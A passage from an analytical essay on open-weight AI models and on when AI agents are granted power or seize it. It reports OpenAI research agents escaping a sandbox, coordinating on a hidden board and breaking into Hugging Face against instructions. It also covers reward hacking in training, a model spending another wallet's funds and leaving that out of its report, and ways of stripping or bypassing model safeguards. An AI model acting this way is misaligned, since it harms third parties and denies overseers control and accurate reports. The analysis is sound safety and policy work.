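The transcripts show that many agents knew this. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent decided not to participate, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

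### What one grantor failed to prevent

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time before they reached Hugging Face. It also had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out when the technical report appeared:

- **May.** Agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
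- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **4–5 July.** The agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about.
- **7 July.** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.

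OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI owned the server and kept the transcripts, so it had the information it needed but interpreted it poorly.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Activity had already fallen sharply because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but nobody seems to have been trying to end the attack.

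The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered its own involvement only because agents later attacked its research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in.

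Better settings might have prevented the break-in. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and general instructions. The automatic reviewer in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these results. They suggest that the operator's choices mattered a great deal, and OpenAI, as the operator, was the only company that could have imposed stricter settings.

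### What one grantor could do afterwards

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could act against every copy of the model. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs, closed 311 areas of the package server that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it had locked away the weights and shut down the work that it knew of using models from the same family. It found and shut down another saved version on 29 July.

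On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced three days later that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, which it had never planned to release.

If a university had run the same test on an open-weight model that behaved the same way, the university could have switched off its own agents, but nobody could have paused the model for everyone else. The developer might never have heard about the attack.

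Central control also made it easier to find out why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI searched millions of training and testing records for similar behaviour, and it could give outside investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts. An open-weight developer could study its own training runs the same way, but it would depend on other operators to keep and share logs.

OpenAI could withdraw its model, but only Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild its machines. If the agents had set up an open-weight model elsewhere, as Claude did in Palisade's tests, restricting access to OpenAI's weights would not have stopped that model.

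### The defenders who needed an open model

Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted AI models to help reconstruct them. It first sent the logs to leading closed models through their providers' services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands.

Fortune (2026) identified the models that refused as Anthropic's, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic's filters thus kept Hugging Face from analysing a break-in that happened after OpenAI had switched off its own filters to test its models.

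Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the model let it finish in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the passwords in it, on Hugging Face's systems. Z.AI had no opportunity to refuse, because it had already published the weights.

A provider can't easily tell who is asking, as when the attackers in Taiwan posed as professional testers. If it refuses everyone, it stops some attackers and some defenders. Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose in advance a capable model they can run themselves, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice.

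That advice suits companies with good hardware. One reader of the disclosure asked whether victims without a large server could manage with a much smaller model, and someone replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines. A provider could also approve trusted defenders in advance, which might have spared Hugging Face the problem. But the victim would still depend on a provider's decision at a time when it couldn't wait for one.

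### The test-network wallet

OpenAI later disclosed a smaller case in which a model took something that belonged to someone else. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was being trained on a coding task that required it to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and publish some programs on Sepolia, a network where developers test software for the Ethereum blockchain. Users pay a fee to publish there, in test tokens with no real-world value.

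OpenAI had allowed the model to publish the programs. But it "supplied no funded wallet and gave no permission" to spend from an account the model found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model first tried and failed to get tokens from services that hand them out free. It then searched 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were publicly known and found one with enough tokens.

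Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent asking, before it spent the testnet ETH, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" It answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned", that tokens on Sepolia were worthless, and that using them was fine. It finished the job and didn't mention in its final report where the funds had come from. OpenAI discovered this three months later, on 25 September, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

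The model's estimate of the harm was reasonable. Anyone who knew the phrase could have spent the tokens, and a human programmer in a hurry might have done the same. But the owner had not agreed, and the model was only guessing that the account was abandoned. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own view of the harm when it needed the owner's permission. The agents at Hugging Face used exposed logins in much the same way. In both cases, an agent got access through somebody's carelessness and used it without authorization.

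An approval prompt could have let a person review the decision to spend the tokens, if that person had understood what they were approving. Even then, OpenAI could only have told the model not to spend them, because OpenAI had no more right than the model to decide that they were free to take. The model also made it harder for OpenAI to correct its reasoning by leaving the source of the funds out of its report.

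### Bad incentives or a bid for power

Both episodes can be read as ordinary engineering failures. On this view, OpenAI gave its models impossible tasks, rewarded them for finishing by any means, left gaps in the sandbox, and got the behavior it had trained for.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, though the interface had no option for this. It took control of its machine to change the time and was rewarded for that too. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

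OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and during some of the training, agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access. Training had therefore already rewarded the habits that appeared at Hugging Face. The longer agents worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely they were to join the board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had solved.

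The agents had the narrow aim of passing a test. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer. When Hugging Face turned out to have no connection to the ExploitGym targets, the agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work lost interest in it. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would presumably have valued the access more. When the agents tried to conceal something, they were mostly trying to hide it from the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

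But some versions of the sceptical reading go too far. The transcripts show agents stating plainly that they were cheating and that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Fortune, writing in July, a month before the transcripts were published, had suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Faulty settings don't fully explain the escape either, because on 5 and 6 July OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found new ones within days.

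The attack also went beyond what any single agent needed for its own task. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 66 showed a general interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. OpenAI thinks the agents' training in teamwork carried over to a setting where nobody had asked for teamwork. This is plausible, but it means agents can accumulate access that none of them has a clear use for.

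One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That view is compatible with most of the sceptical case. Bad incentives explain why the agents sought what was on Hugging Face's servers, and no one has shown that they had any larger goal. They still took it knowingly, against the instructions of OpenAI, the only company that could instruct them. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse for the same reward.

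## Whether someone will always grant the access

OpenAI could lock away the model that attacked Hugging Face because it held every copy, but nobody can lock away a published model. Some people conclude that withholding power from AI is hopeless, because among all the people who can run such a model, someone will always give it whatever it needs. This argument depends partly on the number of people involved, and it holds for some kinds of access much better than for others.

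### The arithmetic

Suppose n people can each grant an agent a certain kind of access, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. All of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one grants the access with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody seems to have measured p for a real case. If p is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| People who can grant the access | Chance that at least one does |
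|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The top row describes a developer that holds the only copy of a model. The bottom row describes access that anyone running a popular open model can grant alone, such as by turning off the approval prompts. It is close to certain that someone will always grant this second kind of access. ChaosGPT's creator, for example, turned off AutoGPT's prompts within a week of AutoGPT's release.

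Other resources have far fewer holders. Suppose 100,000 people run the model, but only 1 in 1,000 has an administrator login for a payment system. Then only 100 people can grant that access, and the chance that any of them does falls to about 1%. The other 99,900 can give their agents complete freedom without changing that figure, although an agent might still break into the system.

The word "always" also implies a long period. If the same 100 people face the choice every year, the chance that at least one of them grants access within ten years is about 10%.

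When p is small, the chance of at least one grant depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of grants. With 100,000 people, that number is 10. A policy that deters 90% of them lowers it to 1, which still leaves a 63% chance of at least one grant. Deterring 99% leaves about a 10% chance. Partial measures therefore achieve little when many people can grant access. They work much better when a resource has few holders, because halving the number of holders then roughly halves the risk.

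The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they share laws, software defaults and news. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is good enough to be worth giving the access to. If it is, each person grants access with probability 1 in 5,000, and if it isn't, nobody does. Each person's average chance of granting access is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 100,000 people does so is now about 50%. A shared cause makes the outcome less certain than the formula suggests. It also gives governments a way to prevent access, because one rule can bind everybody, while thousands of separate refusals still leave others free to grant it.

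People also copy each other, so one grant can lead to hundreds, though imitation doesn't affect whether anyone goes first. An average also doesn't show how willing the keenest people are. If one person is determined to grant the access, it is certain to be granted, however careful the other 99,999 are.

### Honest mistakes and bad intentions

The Center for AI Safety used ChaosGPT as an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the term to describe a problem among people who mean well. Each person estimates the value of some step, with some error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most of them may realise that, but the step is still taken if one person doesn't. The outcome for the whole group therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate,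 much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to publish the same kind of model. Publishing would do harm, and their estimates of its effect are typically off by about as much as the harm itself. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publishing is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 58%. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of publication would be about 1%.

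Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend roughly this way of pooling judgment. People who can act alone should discuss the step with the others, or defer to what the group would decide. The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one member can veto a step, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides and the group does too little.

The curse fits the release of model weights well. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. This can happen even if neither company is reckless.

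It fits ChaosGPT only loosely. The programmer was joking or malicious, not someone who had carefully weighed the destruction of humanity and misjudged it, so comparing estimates with other AutoGPT users wouldn't have helped.

A later idea of Bostrom's, from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is a better match. He suggests that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. His argument relies on three features of today's world: states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

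Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Most people would never do it, but with billions of people, even a tiny chance that any one of them would is enough to expect that someone would. If ChaosGPT's operator was serious, they are one of those few.

But unlike the owner of a homemade nuclear weapon, who needs no one else's permission to cause a catastrophe, someone with an open-weight agent still has to get through other people's defences, unless the agent can do that for them. The hypothesis therefore applies to open weights only if the models become capable enough. The remedies Bostrom considers, which include very intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, also have serious dangers.

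### Who has the hardware

Far more people can download a model than can run it. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into fast memory. People who run models at home usually compress them, often to about half a byte per parameter, which reduces their quality somewhat.

At that size, Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three borders in Palisade's experiment, takes up about 14 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,400 GB. Storing it takes 18 of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 data-centre chips, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on. Very few individuals own that much hardware.

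Most people who want a large model therefore rent one, which is cheap but again leaves them dependent on a provider who can refuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on simulated attacks. At advertised prices, a long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

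Many people can run a small model without anyone's consent, and many can run a big one if a host agrees. Only organisations with powerful hardware can run a big one on their own. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that even these organisations can mostly just use the model, not improve on it, because training a better one takes an AI laboratory's computing power.

None of these groups is easy to count, because so much of the use is private.

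### How far open models lag behind

An operator's willingness to grant access matters more if the model is capable enough to use it well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In 2024 Epoch estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

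The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which dates the four-month finding to 29 May, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture.

During the lag, only a developer and its licensed hosts can supply a given level of ability, but once an open model catches up, anyone with the hardware or a willing host can. In the formula, n then rises from a handful to many thousands and can't fall back.

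AISI published its own estimate in July, for hacking skills only. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

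The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI used fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also says its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the later GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and limited its release because of that ability.

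Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In July AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump. One apparently had done so by September, at least for building attacks.

Five months is still within AISI's range, so GLM-5.3 doesn't by itself show that the gap is shrinking further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, writing in a November report on Chinese models that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The difference between five months and six matters less than what defenders do with the time. Trusted defenders used Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities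 in critical software before a comparable open model appeared. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and the French-speaking hacker's agent got into an insurer through one that had been public for three years.

Closed developers can influence the lag too. The committee says federal investigations caught major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them, which is known as distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October. If they work, the lag might lengthen, though nobody knows how much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation.

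### Models that no longer refuse

The kind of refusal that ChaosGPT met from its helper doesn't last long on an open model. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that users had altered with one popular technique so that they no longer refuse, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime that defined the category more broadly, had already found over 11,000 uncensored models in August 2025.

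These numbers count models, not users. Many of the models are probably variants of each other, and some may have hardly any users. The numbers are better evidence of how easy the alteration has become. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a $400 laptop is now enough. For GLM-5.3, which is much larger, the House committee estimates that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

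The alteration seems to work. CTC at West Point, the US military academy's counter-terrorism centre, describes a benchmark on which altered models had almost no guardrails left. Unaltered models often have weak safeguards too. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attack development or offensive operations. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

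Removing refusals probably doesn't change p much, since people who want to misuse a model want to whether or not it refuses. It changes what happens after they grant the access, because the model no longer refuses their requests. There can also be good reasons to remove refusals. Schwartz mentions security research, and a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre told NPR that police could use altered models to simulate attacks.

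A model that refuses no requests can still violate its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it carried out multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't necessarily give an operator more control over it.

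### Refusal before release

The last party who can refuse on everyone's behalf is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open their models in tiers, based on risk assessments and demonstrated safety. A developer would share a more capable model when there was credible evidence that the risks were manageable, and would otherwise restrict or withhold the model. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because a developer may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have started misusing it.

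The proposal makes sense for any single developer, but the unilateralist's curse applies to it. If four out of five developers adopt tiers and the fifth doesn't, the fifth decides what is publicly available. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for such decisions. Safety practices varied greatly between companies, and Meta had just released its most advanced models with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

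Governments could bind all the developers in their jurisdiction, but they have mostly chosen gentler methods. The EU's voluntary code of practice advises open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced models. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like closed developers, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

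Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. WYSU reports early research in which filtering out content about biological weapons reduced harmful answers. Filtering should remain effective after the model's weights are published better than a trained refusal would, because the user would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. Filtering would be much harder for hacking, which relies on the same skills that make a model good at programming.

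### Hosts that compete

Companies that host models can still refuse access after publication. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should concentrate on them, because companies that provide access are often in the best position to act against misuse. Hugging Face, for example, can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes.

But hosts compete, so the formula also applies to them. If each of 20 hosts has a 95% chance of refusing a certain customer, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64%. In practice it may be higher, because some companies want these customers. Gizmodo describes a startup in Palo Alto that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

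A law could replace the 20 separate decisions with one for hosts in the same country, but it would not reach hosts abroad or people with their own hardware. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that he is already working to keep the software available in case the main platforms take altered models down. It would then take some effort to find, and casual users, the people a takedown mostly deters, might not bother.

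### What export controls can reach

The US government has shown it can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. A similar letter to Z.AI about GLM-5.3 would come too late because the model's weights are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are released, but only at the right chokepoints.

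An article in Just Security argues that controlling the release of American open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open models would send users to Chinese ones.

Chips are easier to control than files. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting advanced chips remotely. According to BIS (2026), the rule should stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm suggests that the bureau may be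 claiming more authority than Congress has given it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence if their chips will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre can't or won't supply this information, the supplier has to resolve that before going ahead.

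This restriction's threshold is far too high for cloud companies to use it to refuse dangerous operators. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. Someone could run roughly 40 copies of Kimi K3 on that many chips. The restriction also covers only companies based in particular countries, so it doesn't apply to a lone operator in Paris or Chicago.

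The rule might affect open models more indirectly. Chinese developers make most of the best ones, and if they find it harder to rent chips for training, their next models may arrive later. That would extend the lag, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people who can run models that are already public.

### The dispute over Chinese models

On 20 November two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also considered whether the United States offers a good enough alternative and concluded that it doesn't.

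They found that Chinese models are already widely used because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column on the report, that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. In August, 60% of the tokens in Americans' requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the coding model for its Cursor editor on Kimi K2.5. Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of the political risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

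The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the main ones:

- prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work;
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- require a kind of ingredients list that shows which models a product contains;
- start a national effort to build American open-weight models.

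None of this was law when the report came out, although the government had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou writes that, as of mid-October, Washington had neither blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation nor imposed a general ban.

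Uren likes the idea of an American alternative but finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the risks to companies that use Chinese models. The report warns that ordinary evaluations might miss hidden problems, but he thinks that is true of any AI system. The committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies.

They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The example is serious, but the main recommendations wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. Banning Chinese models from American government offices doesn't affect which model an attacker uses. The committees mostly worry about dependence on China. But if the concern is that anyone can run an agent without supervision, a successful American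 open model would add to the problem, because its users could remove the safeguards just as easily.

### The case for openness

Some arguments for open models are practical. AISI, which worries about the risks, counts privacy, adaptability and freedom from a provider's changes as benefits, and uses open weights in some of its own safety research. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers. The second Just Security article adds that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

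Other arguments are about power. Weidmann objects that a handful of companies decide what everyone's AI may discuss. He believes that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. Astral Codex Ten compares the choice to being free farmers or corporate serfs. On this view, a single grantor is itself a danger, and publishing weights is valuable because it leaves nobody in that position.

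Industry has largely sided with openness. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, while the Treasury Secretary was describing sanctions as "on the table". OpenAI signed too, but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic said it supports open models without dangerous capabilities.

Astral Codex Ten argues for leaving open models alone for now. Its author doubts they can remain legal in the long run, because he expects criminals to use them for something terrible. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters but react very strongly afterwards, so a ban will probably follow the first serious incident whether or not anyone campaigns for it today. He would rather save political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent system that hides its intentions until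 it is ready to act. He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to prepare for whatever open models do next.

This argument is reasonable for hacking, where the damage is usually spread across many small incidents and people can recover from most of it. He is less sure about bioterrorism. Attacks are so rare that AI might improve from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone tries one, leaving no small disaster to learn from.

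The argument is weaker on what a late ban could achieve. A ban would prevent the release of better models, but the one that caused the disaster and its altered versions would still be on thousands of computers, where people could keep using them for as long as they worked. Defenders would have newer closed models by then, so the old one would gradually become less dangerous to anyone using the newer ones. But many of the insurers and town halls that attackers target are slow even to install updates.

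## Whether granted and seized power can still be told apart

The table below applies the four questions to the five cases.

| Case | Who let the model act | What they were entitled to give | Who could have withdrawn it | What the agents took beyond the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | An anonymous programmer, with OpenAI supplying the model | Their own computer and accounts | The programmer; OpenAI; Twitter, for its own site | Nothing, according to the reports |
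| OpenClaw | Each owner, usually with a provider supplying the model | Their own computer, accounts and money | The owner; the provider, for its model; other services, for their own accounts | Possibly a better place in a gym's queue; one agent also gave an outsider its owner's mail |
| Thailand and Taiwan | The attackers; nobody knows who supplied the models | Their own or rented machines | The attackers; a provider, if there was one; the governments, for their own systems | Access to government systems, on the attackers' orders |
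| Palisade's test | Palisade, with Anthropic and OpenAI supplying the closed models | Everything in the test, including the targets | Palisade; the two companies, for Claude and GPT only | Nothing, though the same actions against a stranger would be seizures |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own machines and network | OpenAI; Hugging Face, for its own servers | Internet access that OpenAI had denied them, then Hugging Face's servers, code and passwords |

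In all five cases, a person or company started the agents and let them work without approving each step, so no agent had to seize its autonomy. In every case except Palisade's test, where one organisation controlled all the machines, most of what an agent might have tried to get belonged to others, so the operator had no authority to grant it.

The cases differ in what the agents took and who wanted them to take it. In Thailand, Taiwan and Palisade's test, the agents were following orders, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their instructions. That was the clearest seizure of the five, and it happened where there was a single grantor, since OpenAI held every copy of the agents' models.

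### The argument for collapse

Someone who thinks open weights have made the distinction pointless might argue like this:

1. The weights of capable models are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Among all the people who can run such a model, someone will let it act without supervision.
3. A model that already has autonomy doesn't need to seize it.
4. Withholding autonomy therefore protects no one, so it makes no difference whether people give an AI system power or it takes power for itself.

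Most of this is right. Someone will almost certainly turn off the approval prompts on any popular model that people can run at home, and is fairly likely to do so on a model that needs a rented data centre. But "protects no one" is a bit strong, because a shopkeeper who keeps the prompts on is safer from her own agent, though not from anyone else's.

The second half of the conclusion, which moves from autonomy to power, needs the further premise that someone will also grant the agent authority over whatever it needs to do serious harm. This premise is false for most of the harms people worry about, because people can give only what they hold. An anonymous user can give an agent a laptop and a bank card, which provide some computing power, an internet connection and whatever the card will buy. The user can't give it control of a power grid, and even a million more downloads of the model wouldn't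 increase the number of people who could.

People sometimes give agents access to things that aren't theirs to share. The Thai operator gave an agent access to a ministry's files, and an engineer at an electricity company could connect an agent to the control system without telling her employer. But in cases like these, tracing the access back eventually leads to either an owner who agreed or a person who broke in or broke the rules. In the ministry's case, it leads to a human intruder. So the agent itself may not have to seize anything, but without the owner's agreement somebody has to, and the owner's defences still work against that person. An electricity company can also vet its engineers and require two of them to approve a dangerous change, but it can't do either with the public.

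The argument that granted and seized power can no longer be told apart is strongest when a harm requires nothing that belongs to anyone else, as with Bostrom's imaginary nuclear weapon made from household materials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) points out that even if a model running on a laptop explained how to make a biological weapon, an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that written instructions don't supply. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, so a seller can still refuse to supply an attacker.

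### Safeguards at the point of use

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote that essay, base their approach to AI risk on the difference between what a system can do and what it has access to. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes two steps to disaster. A more capable system gets more power, and a more powerful system then escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capable systems from becoming dangerously powerful. Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, assume such a system will become powerful, so they concentrate on making it behave well.

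They don't want a person to approve every action. They think this usually turns the person into a rubber stamp, or else makes the product so slow that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other systems:

- least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires;
- monitoring that alerts a human when something unusual happens;
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset limit;
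- designs that let people reverse an action afterwards.

Least privilege would have helped with Ash, the OpenClaw agent that reset its owner's email setup to hide one message. An agent that reads and answers mail does not need permission to change the mail program's configuration.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect models themselves to do much to prevent deliberate misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on how the person uses it. They expect more from spam filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff who know what to look for. These defences suit open-weight models particularly well, since a spam filter works the same way wherever the sender's model runs. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. For example, a model that improves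 its own design still needs the bank's consent.

Their account also relies on people being cautious. They argue that an AI system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. In their example, someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

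Many OpenClaw owners gave the program access to their mail, files and command line when it was only a few months old. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues more generally that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, not the most careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to about 50 uses of prediction software in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, most of which still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

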